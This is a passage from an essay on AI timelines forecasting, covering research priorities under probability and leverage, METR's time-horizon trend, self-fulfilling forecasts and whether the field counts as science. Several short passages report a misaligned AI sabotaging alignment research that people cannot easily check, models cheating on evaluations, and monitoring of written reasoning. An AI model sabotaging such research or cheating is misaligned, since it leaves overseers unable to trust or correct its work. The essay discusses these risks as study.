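plus a constant, and this is highest when x = R. At R = 70 percent, 30 percent of researchers should be studying something else. On this rule, the split that Byrnes describes would suit a field that was at least 95 percent sure of resemblance. His figure is only an impression, and some research on current systems will carry over to others. But even a field that thinks he is probably wrong should have more people checking.

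### Combining probability with leverage

Researchers also have to consider how much they could achieve in each possible future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this leverage, the expected effect of someone's work if a given scenario comes true. For work on preventing an AI takeover,

priority = probability of the scenario × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

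Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compared scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the system, in a world that has hardly adapted to AI. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and current methods may have hit their limits, causing a slump. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI has long been part of ordinary life, and takeoff is probably slower.

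To estimate the value of the future, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later mistakes in how those values develop or combine. For 2027, Taylor's figures were

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

| Scenario | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
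| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill give estimates that differ by a factor of three to five, but they agree that 2035 offers the most leverage. Someone would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 29 percent more (Taylor) or 54 percent more (MacAskill) than in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers who can start immediately might well meet this condition, but that donors probably would not, because a short period leaves little time to spend large sums well. They recommend 2045 to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. They say the ranking is fragile and could reverse if they repeated the exercise on another day.

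The forecast can easily outweigh these differences. Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in either 2027 or 2035. With probabilities of 20 percent for 2027 and 40 percent for 2035, Taylor's values give priorities of 0.042 and 0.108, so 2035 is a much higher priority. Swapping the probabilities changes the priorities to 0.084 and 0.054, which puts 2027 first.

Leverage can also make a forecast matter less. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of early AGI from 60 to 20 percent lowered R from 70 to 50 percent. If work is ten times as valuable when AGI comes early, as Christiano guessed, the early and late cases have weights of 6 and 0.4 before the change, and 2 and 0.8 after it. The weighted value of R then falls only from 87 to 76 percent, and studying current systems looks right under either forecast. Forethought lists many reasons to think the true factor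 is much closer to one.

One difficulty for prosaic alignment is that the current paradigm may be unusually safe. Developers train today's models on human writing, which gives the models a detailed understanding of human values as a starting point. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack this starting point. Systems from other paradigms may therefore need more attention, even if they are less likely to come first.

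### Leaving research for AI to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that research that would take people decades is still worth doing if timelines are short, because AI systems may be able to finish it. People can direct an AI researcher better if they understand the question better, so even a hopelessly incomplete theory gives them something to hand over. Without one, they would have to trust the AI's judgment about what to work on. Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and the foundations of agency, which have few immediate uses.

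One commenter objected that a short timeline still makes such research perhaps ten times less useful, since it takes time away from work on existing models and a mistaken theory might send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that somebody has to assign the AI systems to the work. If AI companies keep most of their computing power for themselves, their leaders will decide which questions the systems work on, and they may give no computing power to a theory they don't respect. Others replied that companies will probably keep selling access to models nearly as good as their best, as they do now, so outside researchers could pursue their own questions.

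The most important objection is that the AI doing the research might itself be misaligned. Shah and colleagues, who discuss a version of this problem, hope that each generation of aligned AI will help to align the next. But they warn that containing a misaligned system won't be enough, because it might sabotage research that people can't easily check. Nesov's argument therefore makes current systems important even if superintelligence doesn't resemble them. If language models are going to finish the theory, people need to know whether they can trust the models with it, so even a researcher who agrees with Byrnes about the final system has a reason to want somebody to study the present ones.

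### Whether better forecasts would help

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people were overrating timelines research. In his view, much of its benefit had come from showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility, which surveys, reports and prominent scientists had already established. A slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade people who still doubted it. He also thought most of the necessary work, such as assessing the risks of new systems and getting competent people into companies and governments, was worth doing as soon as possible, whenever AGI might arrive.

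He also drew on his own experience. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but the forecast hadn't helped them prepare much. People still had to examine each system when it appeared, and some of the risks were impossible to anticipate.

Carl Shulman replied that some decisions depend on the probabilities. A project that is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years justifies twice as much spending if the probability of that doubles. With billions of dollars at stake, this can decide whether a project happens. Brundage conceded that very expensive projects were an exception.

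Brundage also granted that a date one year away would call for different actions from a date a hundred years away, but he regarded both as extremes, outside the range that reasonable people were debating. That range has since widened to include nearer dates. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for automated coding has a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2070. That spread affects decisions, though more forecasting may not narrow it.

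### What is left to forecast

Brundage's experience suggests that researchers learn most by examining systems once they exist, and as of late 2026 they have highly capable ones to examine. METR can test whether a current model cheats, how much it can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well it does research, so nobody has to forecast these things.

Researchers still have to judge whether the next generation of AI systems will share the properties that their methods depend on. They need to consider each property separately, rather than ask whether the new systems will resemble current ones overall, because a new system could keep some of those properties and lose others.

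| Method or decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Developers train AI with feedback on its actions |
| Interpreting transformers | AI systems still use a similar architecture |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model needs to write its reasoning down, and people can understand it |
| Restricting access to dangerous models | Only a few companies can build them |
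| Postponing work on goal drift | Models learn little that is fundamentally new while running |

Goal drift, in the last row, is the possibility that a model's goals shift as it reasons and learns in use, after training. Shah and colleagues left it for later because they thought models were still far behind people at picking up new skills. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for AI, and recommended watching for improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the second version of the test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. That score removes one of the reasons for postponing the research, though it doesn't show that a model's goals will drift.

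Forecasts of single properties are also easier to check than forecasts of AGI. Someone can predict whether the best models of December 2027 will still write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and researchers can check the prediction within about a year. A forecaster could also estimate how long each property will last after AI takes over most AI research, when new designs might replace old ones in months. If people can still read a model's reasoning at that point but not six months later, researchers who rely on reading it have six months to find another method.

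## Whether timelines research resembles a natural science

Shimi's comparison with natural science fits some forecasts better than others. Someone who predicts whether next year's best models will still write out their reasoning is predicting how a physical system will behave. The comparison is weaker for a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047, since nobody can observe the event until it happens.

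Four questions help sort the six forecasting efforts. Does the forecast concern a phenomenon that exists independently of the forecaster? Has anybody measured it? Could the prediction be proved wrong within a few years? Can outsiders check the evidence?

| Effort | Independent phenomenon | Measured | Can fail soon | Open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Partly: chip prices and compute | The inputs, but not the compute AGI needs | The inputs did; the date can't yet | Yes |
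| Kokotajlo's posts of 2021 | Not for the imagined systems | No | The story could; the thought experiment can't | The outcomes, but not the judgment behind them |
| Surveys, panels and markets | Opinions, but not yet AGI | Opinions, yes | Only on nearer milestones | Mostly |
| METR's time horizons | Yes: models' success on tasks | Yes | Within months | The results, but not most of the tasks |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Yes: a company's pace of research | Roughly | Yes, if companies release more data | Mostly not |
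| AI Futures Model | Partly: a feedback loop | A few of its parameters | Yes, and one prediction did | Yes, but many settings are personal judgments |

METR's time horizons come closest to passing all four tests. The study of Anthropic uses some of the best data but is the hardest to check because of Anthropic's redactions. The surveys are easy to misread. Grace's team carefully measured what researchers believed in 2023, but those beliefs provide little evidence about how AI will develop.

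### The case for the likeness

Training a neural network is a physical process, and different laboratories find scaling curves of the same general form whatever their staff believe about AGI. In this respect, a scaling law is like a gas law, which rival chemists can confirm.

Data have also proved forecasters wrong, sometimes quickly. Epoch's measurements showed that Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was far too low, and METR's figures sharply contradicted the AI Futures Model's predictions less than three months after its August update. METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time fit the newest models for less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of companies'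 compute. The pace reported in November was still about tenfold a year, so the prediction has about a year left to come true.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's statistical fit doesn't use the models' release dates. Exponential growth appears only when somebody plots the finished estimates against time, so METR can't have produced it by choosing a particular curve.

But nobody has a good explanation of why the line is so straight. In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) finds it frustrating that the chart's only obvious lesson is that the line goes up, and suspects that horizons have more to do with training data than with time. Kepler's laws similarly described the planets' orbits accurately for decades before Newton explained them, and Kepler was certainly doing science. Unlike planetary orbits, however, a trend in technology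 can change course, and a forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism behind it has no way to predict the change.

Forecasters also need more than scaling laws to predict a date, because managers, investors and regulators decide how much compute a company uses and when. If gw is right that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because the company had fixed its trouble with scaling up, the timing depended on decisions and mistakes inside the company, and no law of neural networks would have predicted it.

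### The Keeling Curve

Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI evaluation at the research organization Transluce, has compared METR's chart to the Keeling curve, the graph of rising carbon dioxide concentration in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling began the measurements in 1958, and scientists have continued them since. In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Steinhardt (2026) argues that good measurements often make regulation possible. For example, oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the European Union now requires satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. He thinks METR's chart could help people plan for AI as carbon dioxide measurements helped them plan for climate change.

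Steinhardt's claim is about usefulness. He grants that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming, but says the right quantity to track for AI is less obvious.

Nguyen and Fithian object that METR's vertical axis shows a statistical estimate, which people can criticize and improve, rather than a direct measurement of a physical quantity. This matters less than it may seem, because climate scientists also rely on estimates. For example, they calculate the planet's average temperature from thousands of weather stations, with considerable statistical adjustment.

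A more serious difference is that METR has to choose its tasks. Two laboratories measuring carbon dioxide in the same air will get the same concentration without having to decide what counts as the gas. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time changed, although the AI systems had not. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time people need for a task poorly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. The same chart for office work in general might not show a meaningful trend.

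Timelines research also has a problem with units, because nobody knows how to convert time horizons into capability. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* distinguishes converting a measurement into the thing it measures from converting that thing into what people care about. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress that came before it. Warming isn't proportional to carbon dioxide concentration either, but physicists know that it rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so they can convert one into the other. Temperature itself lacked a proper scale until thermodynamics supplied one, and Lewis leaves open that a theory of intelligence might do the same for capability, so the problem may only mean that the science is young.

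Lewis's point about how people design tests is harder to answer. Benchmark designers write tests that can distinguish current models, and write new ones when models improve, so the tests change along with the models they measure. He suggests this could explain why time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both seemed to speed up in 2024, in which case the two don't confirm each other. Climate scientists have no equivalent problem, because the atmosphere isn't trained to produce particular readings on their instruments.

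### Morgenstern's objection

The Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, has probably affected emissions, since governments have acted on it. But the warming caused by a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what anyone has read. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasters had no such fixed relationship to rely on.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Morgenstern's 1928 argument that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would lead people to act differently and so change the outcome. He considered this a basic difference between predicting social and natural events. An astronomer who announces the return of a comet has no effect on its orbit, but an economist who announces a recession may cause companies to cut their spending,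 which brings the recession on, or cause a central bank to cut interest rates, which prevents it.

People already act on AI forecasts, some by trying to slow AI down and others by investing in it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart helped build support for slowing AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea reached American front pages in summer 2026. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. The same chart may therefore delay AGI by encouraging regulation and hasten it by attracting investment. Nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know which is larger.

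Moore's Law is the best-known case of a forecast that helped make itself true. Sarma and colleagues describe how it began as an observation about chips and became a plan for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering (changing the world to match the forecast) as opposed to learning (matching the forecast to the world). If the leading companies adopted 2028 as their target for AGI and reached it, the forecasters who had predicted 2028 would seem more skilled than they were.

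### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can still come true when people react to it. Let f be the forecast date and R(f) the date on which the event happens after the forecast has had its effect. A forecast comes true if

R(f) = f

Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper the same year, showed that such a forecast exists if R is continuous and all the dates lie within a fixed range. If the forecast is the earliest date in the range, the event can't happen before it, and if the forecast is the latest date, the event can't happen after it. Since R is continuous, the gap between forecast and event must be zero for some forecast in the range.

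Here is an invented example. Suppose governments slow AI development when experts forecast an early date for AGI and relax when they forecast a late one, so that

R(f) = 2036 − 0.5(f − 2028)

Suppose a forecast of 2028 alarms governments, and AGI arrives in 2036. The forecasters conclude that they should have said 2036, but if they had, governments would have relaxed and AGI would have arrived in 2032. If the arrival year R(f) changes linearly with the forecast year f, these two cases give R(f) = 3050 − 0.5f. A forecast is right only if R(f) = f, which gives 1.5f = 3050 and f ≈ 2033.3, or about April 2033.

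To find that date, the forecasters have to know how strongly people react to a forecast. The next table shows different strengths of reaction, all for the case where a forecast of 2028 leads to AGI in 2036.

| Effect of a forecast one year later | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|
| AGI comes 1.5 years earlier | 2031.2 |
| AGI comes 0.5 years earlier | 2033.3 |
| No effect | 2036 |
| AGI comes 0.5 years later | 2044 |

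In the last row, people react in the opposite way. Early forecasts attract investment, which brings AGI forward, while late forecasts discourage investment. A forecaster can't choose between 2031 and 2044 without knowing whether the forecast will worry governments or attract investors.

In the second row, forecasters could reach an accurate forecast by trial and error if history ran repeatedly and they always published the last outcome as their next forecast. Their forecasts would be 2028, 2036, 2032, 2034 and so on, with the error halving each time. In the first row, they would be 2028, 2036, 2024 and 2042, with the error growing each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine learning. If developers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced, the model is sure to settle down only if the influence is weak enough. Forecasters could hardly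 use trial and error for AGI, because it will arrive only once.

There may also be no correct forecast, because the proof requires R to be continuous and laws often have thresholds. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2029 unless somebody intervenes, and a government will impose a pause lasting until 2040 if the consensus forecast is earlier than 2030. A forecast earlier than 2030 then leads to AGI in 2040, and any other forecast leads to AGI in 2029, so no forecast is correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), by contrast, concludes that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. But this accuracy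 is statistical, so it is more useful to someone who makes thousands of predictions than to someone who forecasts a single date.

Reflexivity could be a serious problem, but it may not be one yet. Morgenstern was worried about forecasts with authority, and no AI forecast has had much. In the invented example, if AGI came only 0.1 years earlier for each year that the forecast moved later, the correct forecast would be about 2035.3. That is less than a year from the answer that ignores the reaction, while forecasters currently disagree by decades. Reflexivity will matter more if forecasters start to agree and governments start to pay attention to their forecasts.

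### Whether conditional forecasts escape

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has said that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. This seems to address the problem that a forecast can affect what it predicts, because a government that slows AI development in response to the forecast would not prove it wrong.

Making forecasts conditional works only by giving up part of the third test. Suppose the forecasters in the invented example had said "2028, if nobody slows it down". If governments then slowed it down and AGI arrived in 2036, nobody would ever learn whether 2028 was right. Forecasters could also excuse a miss by calling an ordinary delay a slowdown. To prevent this, they would have to state in advance what counts as a slowdown, for example whether it includes a company holding back a model for safety tests or a country restricting chip exports.

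The condition also covers only one kind of reader. Investors who believe the forecast may pay for more data centers, and AGI then arrives sooner than it would have without the forecast.

Climate scientists calculate the warming for several possible emissions paths, without trying to predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit. AI forecasters could similarly estimate what models will be able to do if training compute reaches a given level, without predicting whether it will. Whitfill and colleagues did something close to this when they projected time horizons under a compute slowdown. People's reactions to a forecast would then mostly affect its inputs, which it doesn't try to predict. Inputs are harder to separate from results in AI than in climate science, because AI progress also depends on better algorithms, and researchers choose what to work on partly according to what they expect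 to succeed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials who know only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether anything they do would change that chance. They would learn more from a forecast of how the date would change under different policies.

### Artificial things

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon argued that artificial things can be studied scientifically. They obey natural laws, but their form depends on the purposes people want them to serve and the environment they must work in. Engineers learned about early time-sharing computers, which many people used at once, largely by building and observing them.

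On Simon's account, METR's tests of finished models are ordinary empirical research. Forecasting the next generation is different because it requires predicting what developers will want as well as what is physically possible. For example, whether people will be able to read a model's reasoning in 2028 depends partly on how neural networks learn and partly on whether companies keep choosing not to train models to make their reasoning look good. Experiments on today's networks can help answer only the first of these questions.

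Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest fields to evaluate have a number to improve, such as the error of a language model. Next is what he calls normal science, in which researchers judge experiments and interpretations using further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim, and they don't see the answer before they need it. His examples are philosophy, some kinds of political debate, and futurism. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, because their disagreements about it last so long.

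By this standard, timelines research belongs in more than one category. METR can test a prediction about next spring's time horizons long before anybody has to rely on it, but nobody can test a predicted date for AGI that way. Forecasting that date is therefore conceptual research, even when it uses equations. Carlsmith also observes that claims can change category. Early ideas about deceptive AI were conceptual until models became capable enough for experiments. The question of how much AI speeds up AI research also became empirical in 2026, when METR estimated the speedup from a company's own data.

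Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are more skeptical. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity as speculation dressed up in numbers. According to Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, they hold that forecasts of unique, rare or distant events shouldn't inform policy unless the system is "purely physical". This exception is nearly Morgenstern's distinction. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike by calculating the asteroid's path, but nobody can calculate how the AI industry will develop.

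Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that such probabilities can still be useful, including for policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that subjective estimates may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers have ways to handle uncertainty other than asking for a probability.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are somewhat easier to check than forecasts of extinction risk. If AGI arrives, people can score the forecasts of its date, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Forecasters of dates also make many predictions about nearer events, which build up a record. But the objection applies almost as strongly to a forecast such as 2116 for the automation of all labor, because the date is distant, the event is unique, and the answer depends heavily on the question's wording.

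### Validation and independence

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks nearly everything that helps other forecasters improve. Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, and accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark results don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI. Benchmarks also quickly stop being useful. GPT-3 scored 43 percent in 2020 on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86 percent three years later, close to human experts, and since then the test has barely separated the best models. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could correctly fill in a missing answer option in 57 percent of cases, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data.

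Forecasters' reliance on evidence shaped by AI companies is more troubling. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that several forecasters used to measure progress, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released.

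Sarma and colleagues also complain that single teams or individuals produce the influential models and that nobody systematically tries to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. This criticism is fair for the compute-based forecasts of the early 2020s but less so for recent work. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data, and so did ErnestScribbler. titotal criticized the AI 2027 model in detail and earned a bounty for it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. However, most of these people are volunteers or work in AI safety themselves, and nobody is responsible for making sure the checking gets done.

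The RAND review says that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, but the review itself shows how hard it is to get an outside view. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, which people then checked and revised, and it thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. The review discloses this, and neither fact makes its findings wrong.

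In their review, Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of evidence by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in compute and investment high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and specific dates low. The ratings fall as forecasters move from physical inputs toward the event itself. They also give a high rating to the general movement toward earlier dates, because it appears in surveys, markets and models. That seems too generous given their warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all be making the same mistake.

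The review also suggests that the field is in what Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state. Its members don't agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask, so more data may not settle their disputes. Elsewhere the review refers to a "Kuhnian crisis", but for Kuhn a crisis happens when an established paradigm runs into trouble, and AI forecasting has never had an established paradigm. The study of electricity was pre-paradigmatic for decades before it became a normal science, so being pre-paradigmatic now doesn't rule out timelines research becoming one too.

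### Secrecy and the norms of science

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought held modern science together. The norms require scientists to judge a claim without regard to who makes it, share their findings, have no personal stake in the result, and withhold judgment until others have examined the claim. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) apply these norms to claims about AGI.

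Timelines research does surprisingly well on the first norm. Nostalgebraist, titotal and gw all write under pseudonyms, and professional forecasters answered them or changed their work in response. The field also has plenty of skeptics. Altmeyer and colleagues, for example, challenged a paper, widely shared in 2023, which claimed that language models learn literal maps of the world. They fed a small, untrained neural network noisy coordinates of places among many random numbers, and recovered a rough map from its internal activity. The input already contained the coordinates, so finding a map was not a sign of understanding.

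The field does badly on the norms about sharing and personal stakes. Much of the best evidence about how fast AI is improving belongs to companies that compete with one another and raise money from investors. METR's redacted study of Anthropic is the clearest case, because METR's staff saw the evidence and everybody else has to take their word for much of it. They acted as auditors, whose reports can give people good reason to trust a company's accounts but don't let them check the accounts themselves.

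Secret research can still be scientific. The Manhattan Project's physicists did natural science in secret, and others later confirmed their findings. Openness also carries a risk in timelines research that it doesn't in astronomy, because good evidence about what speeds up AI research would help people speed it up. Kokotajlo held back details of his imagined systems for this reason. But forecasts, unlike the Manhattan Project's results, can't wait for outside confirmation, so if Anthropic publishes the redacted evidence in 2035, it will be useful mainly to historians.

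### Closer relatives

Other fields may be better models for timelines research than physics or chemistry. Shimi (2022) pointed toward some of them in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which lists assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without thinking and that alignment researchers can't rely on. One is direct access, the ability to experiment on the thing itself. Geologists, archaeologists and evolutionary biologists also lack it, because they study past events that they can't repeat. Kokotajlo reasoned somewhat as they do when he collected data on old engines to work out why airplanes appeared when they did. Unlike those scientists, however, timelines researchers have no physical remains of their subject to study, because AGI doesn't exist yet.

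Cotra's projections of how much computing a dollar would buy resemble engineering, since engineers have long extrapolated falling costs and treat forecasts as part of a plan. But an engineer who estimates when a bridge will open has a specification of the bridge, and nobody has one for AGI. This is why Cotra's anchors for the compute AGI requires were so far apart.

Economics is probably the field closest to the AI Futures Model and Cotra's analysis of Anthropic. Both use economists' formulas and face the same problems as economics: people respond to incentives and to forecasts, there is only one history to fit, and controlled experiments are rare. Carlsmith mentions economics as a science that is harder to evaluate because economists often have to fit curves to whatever data they have. METR's trial with software developers was one of the few real experiments in timelines research, and METR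 struggled to repeat it.

Sarma and colleagues prefer scenario planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Officials could similarly use an AI forecast to find out what they are unprepared for. This approach suits AI 2027, since a scenario can be useful even if events don't follow it. But if nobody expects a scenario to come true, it can't be refuted. Sarma and colleagues address this by proposing triggers, observable events that should make planners reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. According to METR, agents were already close to this on easily checked work in the year RAND published the review.

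By 2022 Shimi relied less on the comparison with natural science. He had come to think that methods from science and engineering have no automatic priority in alignment, and that researchers need every way of gaining knowledge they can find, as long as they state which one they are using and what it assumes. He was writing about alignment as a whole, but the advice fits forecasting well. One assumption he listed is that a system responds to a push in a simple, predictable way. He noted that social scientists can't assume this, because their predictions alter what they study. Morgenstern made the same point, and it undermines the comparison with natural science much more for forecast dates than for scaling laws.

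Shimi also warned that sociologists who survey a random sample lose all the information about who influences whom. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Grace's team averaged the replies of more than a thousand people, many of whom had presumably read the same news and some of the same forecasts. When the average date moved sharply earlier in 2023, the survey couldn't show how many had examined the evidence themselves and how many had heard that others were changing their minds.
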